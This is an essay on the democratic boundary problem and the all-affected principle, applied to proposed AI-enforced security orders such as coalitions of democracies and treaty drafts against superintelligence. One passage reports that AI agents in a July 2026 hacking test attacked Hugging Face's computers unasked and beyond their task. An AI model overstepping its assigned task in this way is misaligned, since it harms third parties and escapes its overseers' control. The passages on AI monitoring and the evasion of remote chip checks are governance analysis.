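# Does a democratic coalition's mandate bind people outside it? The all-affected principle and AI-enforced security

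## What is the democratic boundary problem, and why can a vote not settle it?

The democratic boundary problem is the question of who should belong to the group, or demos, that makes a democratic decision. Most writers on democracy ask how the members of a demos should vote, deliberate or choose representatives, and assume that the prior question of who those members are has been settled.

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius imagines that the United States government wants to resume atmospheric nuclear tests and expects the fallout to cause several deaths and injuries. It can hold the test over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would reach only Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. American citizens vote on the site in a referendum, and the vast majority choose the border. Even if the count was honest and every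 citizen had one vote, something still seems wrong, and a larger majority would not fix it, because the people who would be exposed to the fallout could not vote.

Arrhenius invented that case, but he also gives real ones. The Swedish parliament controlled where the Barsebäck nuclear plant was built. The Danes had hardly any democratic influence over the choice, even though all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant. Similarly, only residents of the city of Stockholm could vote in its referendum on congestion charges, which excluded commuters from the suburbs.

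Some proposals about advanced artificial intelligence raise the same difficulty for most of the world. Under these proposals, a coalition of states, often democracies, would use its lead in AI to stop dangerous AI development and weapons activity everywhere, and AI systems would monitor and enforce the rules. The members' voters and legislatures might well authorise this security order, which would give the coalition a mandate. But most of the people the order restricts would not be citizens of any member state and would have had no vote on it.

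### Who are the people?

The boundary problem arose before it had a name. During the First World War the American president Woodrow Wilson proposed that peoples should govern themselves, and the peace settlement of 1919 partly applied this idea by creating new states and holding local plebiscites. In 1956 the lawyer Ivor Jennings called the doctrine ridiculous, because "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people". *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* (Whelan, 1994) opens with that remark and shows how much the choice of "the people" mattered. In Schleswig, between Germany and Denmark, the plebiscite was held in a number of small units, and the new border followed the voting patterns. The peacemakers treated the Czechs as one people and gave them a state that included many border areas with German majorities. If they had treated those areas like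 Schleswig, the Germans there could have voted on which state to join. Instead, those Germans became a minority, with the lesser rights of a minority. Someone had to choose the voting unit before anyone could count votes, and that choice largely determined the result.

Northern Ireland shows that a shared commitment to democracy does little to settle where the boundary should be. As Arrhenius describes it, an old-style Unionist would want a referendum in the United Kingdom as a whole, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone, and an Irish nationalist would regard either boundary as a kind of gerrymander. Both can be sincere democrats and still disagree about which majority matters.

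Frederick Whelan, an American political scientist, named the boundary problem in 1983. He called it "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically". Song (2012) quotes this passage in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* to dispute the conclusion Whelan drew from it. Whelan's reason is a regress, which an invented village can illustrate.

Sixty people meet in a village hall and pass a rule that also applies to a hundred people who live outside the village. Someone objects that the hundred should have had a vote, so the chair proposes a ballot on who may vote. If just the sixty take part, they may decide by 55 to 5 that only people in the hall may vote. If all 160 take part, and the hundred all want a say, the same motion fails by 105 to 55. Both counts are correct, so the village cannot tell which result is valid unless it already knows who was entitled to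 vote on who may vote. A third ballot on that question would need an electorate too, and so on without end.

A vote by the sixty to confirm their own membership would not settle who belongs, because any group could pass that test, including one that a dictator had picked. The chair could end the series by declaring that everybody in the world may vote, but the chair would then have decided without a vote that everybody belongs.

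The economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted something like the first way out. He held that each people may define itself as it likes, and that outsiders who dislike the result have no grounds to call it undemocratic. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who did most to draw attention to the question, thought this absurd. He pointed out that by Schumpeter's standard, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote.

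The regress can also be harmless. If the sixty and the 160 would reach the same decision, nobody needs to choose between the two electorates to know what to do. The regress matters when the people left out would have voted differently and there were enough of them to change the outcome, which is a real possibility for any rule that a few countries make for the rest.

Whelan concluded that democratic theory offers no solution to disputes about boundaries, and Dahl largely agreed. Song accepts that the problem is viciously circular if democracy is only a procedure. But she thinks democracy also consists of values, above all the equality of its members, and that these values can guide the choice of a demos even though a vote cannot. Arrhenius reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that if democracy is a practical method for making decisions, its failure to choose its own users is no criticism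 of it, because whatever ideal led people to adopt the method can settle who they should be. If democracy is itself an ideal, for instance about the fair distribution of power, that ideal may determine who should have a share. Beckman, Maltais and Hultin Rosenberg (2019) add that people who declare the problem insoluble lose the means to criticise common ideas about who has standing to take part.

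These replies seem right, and without them the Mexicans in the nuclear case would have no complaint under democratic theory. But they don't show that a vote can settle who should have a say. That question has to be argued on its merits, so a coalition asked why outsiders had no say cannot answer by citing the size of its majority at home.

### Three standard answers

Theorists have mostly looked for those reasons in one of three principles. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision coerces or commands. The affinity principle gives a say to people who share a nationality, a culture or similar social ties.

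The three principles can give different answers in the same case. The all-affected principle would have included the Mexicans near the border in the referendum, while the affinity principle would have excluded them. The all-subjected principle is harder to apply, because fallout is not a command backed by a penalty. People have long disputed whether an effect on someone's interests is enough to earn them a vote, and what exactly counts as subjection. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) doubts that any of the three works as a general rule. It argues that the right allocation of decision-making power depends on the values behind a given practice and on what is feasible, so a university appointing a lecturer and a state electing a parliament need not follow the same principle.

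### Domain, constituency and scope

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, has a different complaint about the search for one principle. He thinks that it runs together three things which can vary separately. The constituency is the set of people entitled to take part in deciding. The domain is where, and to whom, the decisions apply. The scope is the range of issues that the body may decide. (Dahl used the words differently: his "domain" is the set of persons who make up the unit, which is closer to Miller's constituency.)

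Miller's example of a limited scope is Oxford City Council, which can decide about rubbish collection inside the city but not about health services. This limit need not be seen as undemocratic. Ideally, constituency, domain and scope fit together, so that a body of people decides, for the area that they and only they inhabit, on matters that are properly theirs. A poor fit can be repaired by changing any of the three, and someone who thinks only about the franchise will miss two of these options. In the nuclear case, the Americans could widen the constituency by letting Mexicans vote, narrow the domain by confining the effects of their tests to their own territory, or cut the scope by giving up atmospheric tests as something that no national electorate may choose.

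A coalition's mandate has a constituency, which is the voters of the member states. It normally also names a scope, such as dangerous AI and weapons activity, but it leaves open the domain, meaning where the rules hold. The mandate may say that its rules hold worldwide, but this only asserts a domain, and the regress explains why the voters cannot justify that assertion by voting for it. Similarly, if Oxford's councillors voted unanimously to run Reading's rubbish collection, they would have a constituency and a scope, but the vote would not give them authority in Reading.

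The open question about domain also reopens the question of who should vote. If the domain is the whole world, a constituency made up of the members' citizens no longer matches it. The coalition could ease the mismatch by applying its rules only to members and to states that agree to them, or by giving outsiders some part in the decisions. It could also keep the list of forbidden activities very short, though even a short list would apply to people who had no vote on it.

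Miller regards laws that reach across borders as extensions of domain that democracy cannot justify, except where self-defence requires them. He would have states make reciprocal arrangements instead. His example of self-defence is warding off an imminent terrorist attack. Supporters of a security order would want to bring much of it under that exception, and some of it may belong there. But showing that force is permissible in self-defence does not show that the people it is used against have a duty to obey.

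### Permission, justified enforcement and authority

A mandate might give a coalition several things, and we can use an everyday case to tell them apart. The residents of a street vote 48 to 2 to set up a neighbourhood watch. Volunteers will patrol at night, and nobody may walk through the street after eleven. At midnight a volunteer stops a woman from another part of town.

The vote did give the volunteer permission to cross the residents' front gardens, spend their subscriptions on torches and act in their name, so they cannot complain when he does. But people who consent usually give up only claims of their own, and the residents could not give up the woman's claim to walk down a public street without interference.

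Suppose next that she is pouring petrol through a letterbox. The volunteer may pull her away from the door, by force if he must, and so may a stranger who has never heard of the watch. The danger to the people asleep inside justifies this enforcement. The 48 votes add very little to the justification, although they might bear on whether the volunteer has any training or answers to anyone for his mistakes. *Who Should Decide?* gives a milder example, in which someone insists on entering your flat. You or the police may keep him out, and it would be absurd to require that he first take part in the decision.

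Now suppose she is only walking home. The volunteer tells her about the eleven o'clock rule and asks her to turn back. If the watch has authority over her, she has a duty to turn back because the watch has decided that she should. If the residents had picked ten o'clock, she would have had the duty from ten. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent because it comes from the source of the order rather than the merits of what the order requires. She may have other reasons to comply, such as avoiding a confrontation, but it is much harder to see where a duty would come from.

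The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) makes a similar distinction between the liberty to issue and enforce directives, which someone can have even if nobody is bound to obey, and the power to impose duties by issuing them. A fuller "right to rule" combines the two and adds a claim on the subjects that they do their duty. The entry also describes an intermediate position, in which people have a duty not to interfere with enforcement but no duty to obey. A neighbour who sees the volunteer struggling with the arsonist should not hold the volunteer back, whatever she thinks of the curfew. Foreign states are in roughly the same position, since they should not interfere with a legitimate government's work but need not obey its orders.

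In ordinary speech, people use the word "legitimate" without marking these differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes that some philosophers, including John Rawls, use it primarily for justified coercive power, while others tie it to authority. So two people can agree that a coalition's action was legitimate and mean different things by it.

It is also not obvious that a vote has authority even over the people entitled to take part in it. *Who Should Decide?* imagines a neighbourhood referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify the streets. One resident has the right to vote but takes no interest and stays at home, and the majority adopts the scheme. The chapter suggests that, intuitively, he does not have to pay. Some readers will be less sure, since he could have voted. The woman on the dark street had no such chance, so if she has a duty to the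 watch, it must rest on something other than the residents' ballot. Theories of political authority offer several possible grounds, including consent and the benefits that an authority brings.

A coalition's authority over outsiders matters for rules that could reasonably have been different, such as how large a computation needs a licence or how often a laboratory must admit inspectors. A man building a weapon to start a pandemic had a duty to stop before any coalition existed, so stopping him by force may need no authority over him. A harder case is the head of a laboratory outside the coalition whose work is safe, and who keeps to her own government's limit but exceeds the coalition's. She has done wrong only if people she could not vote for had the authority to bind her.

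## What would an AI-enforced security order do to people outside the coalition?

The mildest of the published proposals would mainly have members refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders. The most severe would allow a member to sabotage or destroy a data centre in a country that had never joined.

### Coalitions of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an early version of such an order, which he called an entente, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, restrict their adversaries' access to chips, and use the resulting lead to gain military superiority. They would also offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported their strategy. He hoped that even their worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and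 accept the offer.

He developed the idea in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that democracies should form a coalition and draw in other countries by making it "less and less attractive to be outside it". Members would share chips and the machines that make them, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another against adversaries' AI. He also thinks coordination could help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries, for example through faster testing of new drugs. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

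Amodei is not entirely clear about who would go without chips in the meantime. In one sentence he would deny the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another he would deny it to "adversaries". A neutral country that threatens nobody would lose access on the first reading and keep it on the second. The first reading seems closer to his meaning, since he also wants it to be clear what countries would lose by staying outside, but a coalition could adopt either.

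Amodei also writes that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". In context this seems to be a promise to members, but nothing in his plan would let the coalition make laws for non-members. Refusing to sell to them is also different from giving them orders. A garage owner who won't sell a man petrol hasn't ordered him to stay at home, even if the next garage is a hundred miles away.

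A coalition can shape what a country does without commanding it. Amodei compares a nation that lacks powerful AI, or has fallen three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A government in that position would keep its formal authority but would struggle to refuse much of what the coalition asked.

In September 2026 Amodei gave some governments outside the coalition a larger role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed slowing AI development in three steps. Companies would admit independent evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, he would start with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. More ambitious agreements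 might include a mutual "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of coordination in the essay, ending with a full pause.

The coalition would keep withholding advanced chips throughout. When Amodei restated the plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would then help negotiate some of the limits but still be unable to buy advanced chips from the coalition. Most other non-members would have far less to bargain with, because a country without a leading AI company can't offer to slow one down.

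Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 suggest that the rules would matter well beyond the coalition's members. In the better scenario, the United States keeps its advantage in computing power and "democracies set the rules and norms around AI". In the worse one, authoritarian regimes shape them instead. Democracies and authoritarian regimes would not be competing to set the rules if democracies were making them only for themselves.

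Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, addressed non-members more explicitly in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Coalition members would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also jointly stop non-members from undercutting these commitments, using tools such as export controls on chips and cloud computing. A non-member could therefore lose access to hardware because it allowed reckless AI development at home, even if it was not a military rival of any member.

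The closest existing group to such a coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips. Its founding declaration committed members to cooperate on investment and protect sensitive technology, but it created no inspectors and no power to shut down anyone's computers. Pax Silica is also not a coalition of democracies, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026.

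### The treaty drafts

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want a much stricter order. They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could kill everyone, and that governments should stop anyone from building it until they know how to do so safely. One version of their proposed agreement is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains another.

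Article I is nearly the same in both. Only parties may carry out AI work that needs international supervision, or own chips that could lead to superintelligence without that supervision, a restriction imposed "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Each party also promises to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures that other parties take against such development in non-party states.

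Under the version on the book's website, parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, but a sale to a non-party would face a presumption of denial. Parties would need authorisation to sell non-parties even advanced chips not designed for AI, and the definition of "advanced" goes back to the 28-nanometre manufacturing process, which is more than a decade old. The draft also encourages parties to look for dangerous AI activity in non-party countries, using methods that could include satellites, thermal imaging, signals intelligence and cyber operations.

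Article XII would allow a party to take "protective actions" if it had credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, was working towards superintelligence or was about to start. The party could sabotage the work through a cyber operation, seize the chips, or use military force to disable the hardware. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort except in emergencies. The acting state would publish its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the action to annex territory or change a regime. A council of the treaty's agency would review each action afterwards.

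The article appeals to the right of self-defence, so the drafters justify the use of force by the danger and not by anyone's vote. In the terms introduced earlier, they claim justified enforcement. But they also write as though the treaty's rules already bound non-parties. Under Article IV, "each Party agrees" to ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure the scale of training. States that have not signed have not agreed to this ban, yet Article XII allows action against them if their work aims at superintelligence "in violation of" Article IV, among other articles.

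The definitions widen the gap because, under them, parties are to assume that any unauthorised development beyond those limits aims at superintelligence. A party would only have to show that a foreign company had exceeded a limit, not that it wanted to build superintelligence. The drafters say to treat their numbers as guesses. Someone could accept the self-defence argument for acting against a laboratory on the verge of superintelligence and still doubt that the argument covers a company slightly over a limit the company never agreed to.

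Non-parties would also have little recourse. Any party could complain that another had misused a protective action, but the draft gives no such right to a non-party whose data centre was hit. A state could withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, after surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters, but it would remain subject to protective actions, as would a state that never joined.

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its executive council. They expect nearly all other states to follow, "even if some are reluctant", and mention economic sanctions where stronger incentives are needed. Such a coalition could not claim that its members' voters had authorised it, because China does not hold competitive national elections.

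In these texts, the people who ask for the strongest powers over outsiders don't rely on democracy. Amodei does, but he asks mostly for control of trade and a stronger common defence. A democratic coalition might still adopt some of the treaty's powers, particularly if export controls failed to stop a dangerous project. Its leaders would then be tempted to cite their mandate as a reason for outsiders to obey.

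### What AI would change

States already restrict exports, spy on one another and occasionally attack each other's weapons sites, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. With advanced AI, a coalition could do these things to many more people, much faster, and with less help from people in the places affected.

An intelligence agency today can collect far more than its analysts can read, so most people escape attention because nobody has time to look at them. Amodei warns that AI could analyse widely available information at massive scale. He imagines a country with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in its data centres and suggests it might assign ten million of them to intelligence. A coalition with a fraction of that capacity could watch every sizeable computing site in the world as closely as states now watch a few nuclear plants.

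An AI-enforced order could also act within minutes of a warning. This may sometimes be necessary, and the book-site treaty cites the speed of the threat as a reason to allow pre-emptive action, but it leaves people outside the coalition less time to explain themselves. While inspectors book flights and apply for visas, the owner of a suspected site can produce records and her government can protest. If software shuts the site down overnight, she has to persuade the coalition to undo a decision it has already carried out.

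AI enforcement would probably affect outsiders most by removing the need for local officials. Foreign rules have usually depended on someone local to enforce them, such as a customs officer or the engineer who opens the gate. These people can delay, and their government can tell them not to help at all, which gives outsiders an informal veto even when they have no vote. Amodei similarly writes that trained soldiers are more likely than an automated drone force to object to illegal orders.

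He raises this mainly as a danger to citizens of democracies. He would ban domestic use of fully autonomous weapons but thinks there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. He also proposes giving anyone facing adverse government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He would write this into American law, for instance as part of the right to a lawyer, but an engineer abroad whose computers stop working would have no hearing in which to use that AI.

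For now, enforcement without local help has technical limits. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can't check what chips are doing without knowing where they are, and that reliable checks will probably need physical access at first. Remote checks are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by not updating the chips' software. The New Indian Express piece adds that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. A coalition that controlled the factories could build a remote switch into new chips before shipping them, but it would still have to find the older chips.

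These limits apply less to denial and sabotage. A state can stop its own companies from exporting without help from foreign officials, and breaking a machine can require less access than verifying what it is doing. So for some time a coalition may find it easier to disable foreign computers than to determine which ones to disable.

### An invented coalition and four outsiders

Suppose a coalition of democracies has 1.0 billion citizens in a world of 8.2 billion people. It holds a referendum on a security order that would bind everyone in the world, and 60% vote in favour. To keep the sums simple, count every citizen, including children, as a voter. Then 600 million people have endorsed the order, about 7% of those it binds. Even a unanimous vote would raise that share to only 12%.

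The other 7.2 billion people do not necessarily oppose the order. If half of them supported it, they and the 600 million supporters inside the coalition would total 4.2 billion, a narrow majority of humanity. The coalition does not know how many of them do, because it asked only its own citizens.

Under the order, coalition members sell no AI chips to outsiders, AI systems monitor computing activity worldwide, and the coalition remotely disables any unlicensed computing cluster with more capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips. The sixteen-chip figure comes from the treaty drafts, which let parties keep larger clusters only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own that many.

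*Denied inputs.* A patient in a non-member country is waiting for a diagnosis, and no supplier will sell her hospital the two AI chips it wants for a program that reads scans. The ban on sales has no minimum, so it covers two chips even though they are far below the sixteen-chip limit on the clusters people may run. The treaty draft on the book's website also sets no minimum for sales. Its agency could make exceptions for medical technology, but these would relax the limits on training, not the presumption against selling chips to non-parties.

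The coalition has only declined to trade, which states do all the time, and hasn't ordered the patient or the hospital to do anything. But its members control nearly the whole supply, so the hospital can't buy elsewhere. The coalition could reduce the loss by letting the hospital use a computing service based in a member state, though it could then withdraw that service at any time.

*Monitoring.* Monitoring covers the hospital too, along with millions of people who have never thought of building an AI model. Most will not notice it, and it may never lead to action against them, but they still lose some privacy to foreign officials they can't vote out. The information could also do harm if it leaked, or if a later government used it for something else. Scher and colleagues concede that a system which tracks researchers and centralises AI infrastructure could be used for authoritarian abuse,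 although they think the present race towards superintelligence carries a greater risk of such abuse.

*Prevented activity.* An engineer, also in a non-member country, uses forty H100 GPUs to forecast floods. She bought them before the coalition existed, and her government allows her to use them. The coalition disables them because she has no licence. To apply for one, she would have had to accept the coalition's inspectors and conditions.

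Her cluster was very unlikely to produce anything dangerous soon. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so even at full speed forty of them would need between nine and ten months to reach the 10^24 operations at which the drafts ban a training run. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed for long. The coalition limits what she can own because it can't easily see what she is doing with it. Scher and colleagues defend their sixteen-chip limit by arguing that a prohibited training run would be too slow to be practical on smaller clusters.

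This may well be a sensible precaution, but it restricts the engineer because of what someone else might do with similar equipment, and it takes away something she already had. Unlike the patient, she also faces a rule backed by a sanction. If she repairs the machines and carries on without a licence, the coalition will disable them again.

*Enforcement errors.* A resident of another non-member country lives next to a data centre that the coalition wrongly suspects of running an unlicensed cluster. The coalition disables the site through its power controls, which causes a fault that spreads to the local grid, and her building loses electricity for three days in winter. She had no connection with the data centre and could not have avoided the harm by following any rule.

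Mistakes like this could be common even if the monitoring were very accurate. Suppose there are 10,000 large computing sites outside the coalition and ten of them are breaking the rules. A system that catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites would raise about ten correct alarms and about a hundred false ones. Human reviewers could dismiss many of the false alarms, but only if the coalition gave them time to look, and it might be reluctant to wait if it feared a catastrophe.

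The AI systems used to disable foreign clusters might also exceed their instructions. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cites the incident as a main reason for slowing down, because nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets and the attacks had nothing to do with their task. A coalition that used similar agents against foreign clusters would expose the clusters' neighbours to the same kind of failure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a treaty that openly accepts some of this risk, asking parties to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

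Everyone gains some protection if the order works. The Toda Peace Institute, which criticises Amodei's coalition as a closed group of states governing risks that cross its borders, points out that a biological weapon made with AI would threaten people whatever their government's geopolitical alignment. By preventing one, the coalition might save the lives of the patient, the engineer and the resident.

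A dissident living under an autocracy outside the coalition may gain more from the order than the citizens who voted for it. Her government wants to use AI to read every citizen's messages and predict who will protest. Without new chips, it has to use a cruder system, and she can go on meeting her friends. Amodei worries that powerful AI could make this sort of repression permanent.

The coalition also monitors her country, so her safety depends on who its members are and what they do with the information they collect. If members gave her government intelligence in return for cooperation on AI safety, she could be worse off. If she lived in China, her own government would be one of the two running the order under the coalition that Scher and colleagues describe.

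## Does being affected by the order give outsiders a right to a say?

People who complain that nobody outside the coalition could vote on its order are usually relying on the all-affected principle. In his chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Mark Warren traces the principle back at least to the Justinian Code of Roman law and the maxim "what touches all must be approved by all".

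Cases that support the all-affected principle are easy to find. Arrhenius observes that Icelanders should have no say in what schools in Waco, Texas, teach, but that they might deserve a say over the teachers' hair spray if it destroyed the ozone layer. The political theorist Robert Goodin gives the example of fishing quotas in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A government's quota binds only its own fishermen but also affects foreigners who fish the same waters. If only the people bound by the quota had a say, the foreigners would have none.

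Theorists disagree about what sort of say the principle requires. Arrhenius thinks people should have more influence the more they have at stake, and that this influence could be a vote, a veto, or a right to make proposals or join the discussion. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, criticises a stricter version that gives competent adults an equal right to take part if and only if a decision is likely to significantly affect their interests.

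### Actually, probably or possibly affected

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether people have a right to a say only if a decision actually affects their interests, or also if it probably or possibly does. The answer matters to the resident who lost her electricity when the coalition wrongly disabled the data centre next door.

If only actual effects count, she had a right to a say, but nobody could have known this until her lights went out. If probable effects count, the neighbours of other innocent sites may have had a claim too, depending on how likely an effect has to be. The monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, so each of those neighbourhoods faced a risk of about one in a hundred before any human review. If possible effects count, the coalition must also include people it could have put at risk but didn't, for instance because it chose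 to watch a different kind of site.

Goodin argues that the version about actual effects is incoherent. An electorate has to exist before it can decide anything, but on this version its membership depends on what it decides. Suppose the coalition can monitor the northern half of a continent or the southern half, but not both. If northerners vote to monitor the south, the decision changes things only for southerners, so the northerners had no right to make it, even though they clearly had a stake in the choice. The same is true of southerners if they vote to monitor the north.

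The obvious repair is to include everyone whom any option on the ballot would affect, but this lets whoever writes the ballot influence who may vote. Suppose the coalition offers a choice between limits of sixteen and thirty-two chips. The engineer who forecasts floods owns forty, so she loses her cluster either way. She has nothing at stake in the choice and therefore gets no vote. If the ballot also offered a limit of sixty-four, she would get a vote, because she would have a great deal at stake.

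To avoid this, Goodin extends the principle to the agenda, so that people also have a say over what goes on the ballot. Almost anything could go on it. The coalition might spend its monitoring budget on vaccines instead, so everyone who would have received a vaccine has an interest in the decision. As Lagerspetz puts it, any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have been spent on another. Goodin accepts that ideally, almost everyone alive would therefore vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made.

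He doesn't think this is feasible. In 2007 he suggested that a globally agreed body of law could come close to the ideal by compensating people for effects on their interests. In his chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* he prefers a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone affected by what states do beyond their borders would have a vote.

### What Goodin's argument does to the coalition

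On Goodin's version, 8.2 billion people should have taken part in the coalition's referendum, but it admitted only 1.0 billion. But the coalition's citizens also break the principle when they vote on their own pensions or build a motorway, because they could have spent that money on people abroad, who have no vote. An outsider would then have the same kind of complaint about the security order as about the motorway. A defender of the coalition could reasonably say that a principle that condemns both gives no particular reason to object to security orders.

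Lagerspetz similarly objects that the all-affected principle appealed to people because it seemed to show where to draw the boundaries of a demos, but on Goodin's reading the ideal demos has no boundaries. Any real institution must have some, so we need another principle to decide where they go.

The coalition might reply that a billion voters is the closest thing to a world electorate that anyone can now organise. Lagerspetz gives two reasons to doubt this. Whatever makes a world vote impractical or unwise may also count against a vote by a smaller group, and we have no agreed way of measuring closeness to the ideal. A referendum of a billion people in rich democracies includes many more voters than an assembly of a thousand people drawn by lot from every country, but the assembly includes many more kinds of outsider, so it isn't obvious which is closer to the ideal.

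Arrhenius thinks we can avoid Goodin's conclusion. He asks whether the available options differ in value for a person, not whether the chosen option leaves her better or worse off than before. Suppose one policy gives group X ten units of benefit and leaves group Y ten units worse off, while another gives X five and leaves Y unchanged. Y has ten units at stake and X has five, even if the decision-makers pick the second policy. We can work this out before anyone votes, and we needn't include people who would have had something at stake in some other choice.

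This covers the northerners and southerners, who have a stake whichever half the coalition monitors. It covers the engineer only if "the available options" means what the coalition could realistically do, not just what it put on the ballot. Arrhenius can accept that broader reading because he thinks that who is affected is a matter for evidence and argument and doesn't need a vote. If a limit of sixty-four chips would have been a serious option, the engineer had a stake in the decision however the coalition worded its question.

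On this reading the principle still keeps Icelanders out of the Waco school board, and most foreigners have too little at stake in a motorway to matter. A worldwide security order would still include nearly everyone, although a man whose computer the coalition scans once a year would have much less claim to influence than the engineer. (Whether votes should vary in weight with people's stakes is a further question, which belongs with the practical ways of giving outsiders a say.)

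### Why should being affected matter?

Even a workable version of the principle needs to explain why being affected by a decision should give someone a say in it. A new bakery affects the old one across the road, sometimes badly, but few people think the old baker should have had a vote on whether it opened. In *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, Miklosi (2012) argues that people who use the principle to defend global democracy don't say clearly enough what is wrong with being affected.

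Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, looked for a reason why being affected by a decision should give someone a say in it. They found three in the literature: a say protects people's interests, lets them govern themselves and improves their welfare. They argue that all three fail, and they also propose and reject two reasons of their own, equal relations and fairness. To pass their demanding test, a reason must explain why being affected is itself grounds for including someone. It isn't enough for the reason to happen to favour many of the same people.

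The coalition case shows how hard this test is to pass. For example, one vote among 8.2 billion would do almost nothing to save the engineer's forty chips, while an independent court that heard appeals might save them. If the aim is to protect her interests, she should get whatever protects them best, which may not be a share in the decision.

Self-government has more appeal, since people dislike living under decisions they had no part in making. But if the engineer votes against the limit and loses, she has no more control over her cluster than she had before. In *Who Should Decide?*, the political philosopher Laura Valentini similarly doubts that taking part is enough for a minority to keep its autonomy when the majority coerces it.

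Self-government also seems to require leaving some people out of a vote. Lagerspetz imagines that a decision affects a thousand people and that a million others, whom it hardly affects, may vote on it too. Goodin thinks the extra voters do no harm, because people with no stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters have prejudices and mistaken ideas about their interests. If just 51% of the million lean one way, they produce a majority of 20,000, which the thousand can't overturn. When the coalition's citizens vote on whether a foreign hospital may buy two chips, many of them, like the million, are hardly affected by the decision.

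Whether welfare is a reason to give outsiders a say depends on the facts. Outsiders often know things about their own lives that a distant official would miss, which is a good reason to involve them. But if a small panel of engineers and doctors would choose rules that left everybody better off, welfare would be a reason to let the panel decide.

The ideal of equal relations doesn't fully explain why being affected should give outsiders a say, though it may look like the most promising reason. A coalition that decides for everyone else, while nobody else decides for it, seems to treat outsiders as inferiors. But much of the trouble is the coalition's power, which outsiders could object to even if the coalition never used it and so never affected them. An appeal to fairness would still have to explain why a fair share of power should depend on what someone has at stake, rather than being equal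 for everyone.

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen conclude that we should withhold belief in the principle, keep looking for its ground, or both. They don't claim to have refuted it. In another paper from the same year, *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, they are more hopeful about the boundary problem as a whole. They think at least some accounts of why democracy is valuable settle who should belong to the demos, although different accounts settle it differently.

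Arrhenius begins with cases, and thinks we should accept his ideal of fairly distributed power if it fits our considered judgements. On this method, our judgement about the vote to send fallout into Mexico is evidence for the all-affected principle, even if nobody has yet found a deeper reason for the principle. Similarly, people were right to be confident that torture was wrong long before philosophers agreed why. Arrhenius admits that he has not given a full defence, and he does not address the argument that fairness fails to support the principle.

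The cases may also support the all-affected principle less than Arrhenius needs them to. The fallout would kill people who had done nothing to deserve it, and this by itself explains much of what was wrong with the vote. If the Mexicans had voted too and lost, the test would still have killed them. Arrhenius can also adjust what counts as "relevantly affected" and what counts as "influence" whenever the principle seems to give the wrong answer. This makes the principle hard to refute, but it also makes a good fit with our judgements weaker evidence than it would be for a more rigid principle.

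The all-affected principle therefore has more problems than its popularity suggests. It still seems a mistake to dismiss the claims that outsiders base on it. Most people feel that the engineer has a complaint that an uninvolved stranger lacks, and a theory that couldn't account for this would also have a gap. It is still unclear what the complaint entitles her to.

### The rejected suitors

The best-known objection to the principle comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. In his example, four men propose marriage to a woman, and her answer will greatly affect all of them. Nobody thinks the five should vote on it. *Thesis Proposal Review*, an abstract for a talk at the Australian National University, adds a case about betting. If Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's proposal, her decision affects Sherlock, but placing the bet doesn't give him a say in it.

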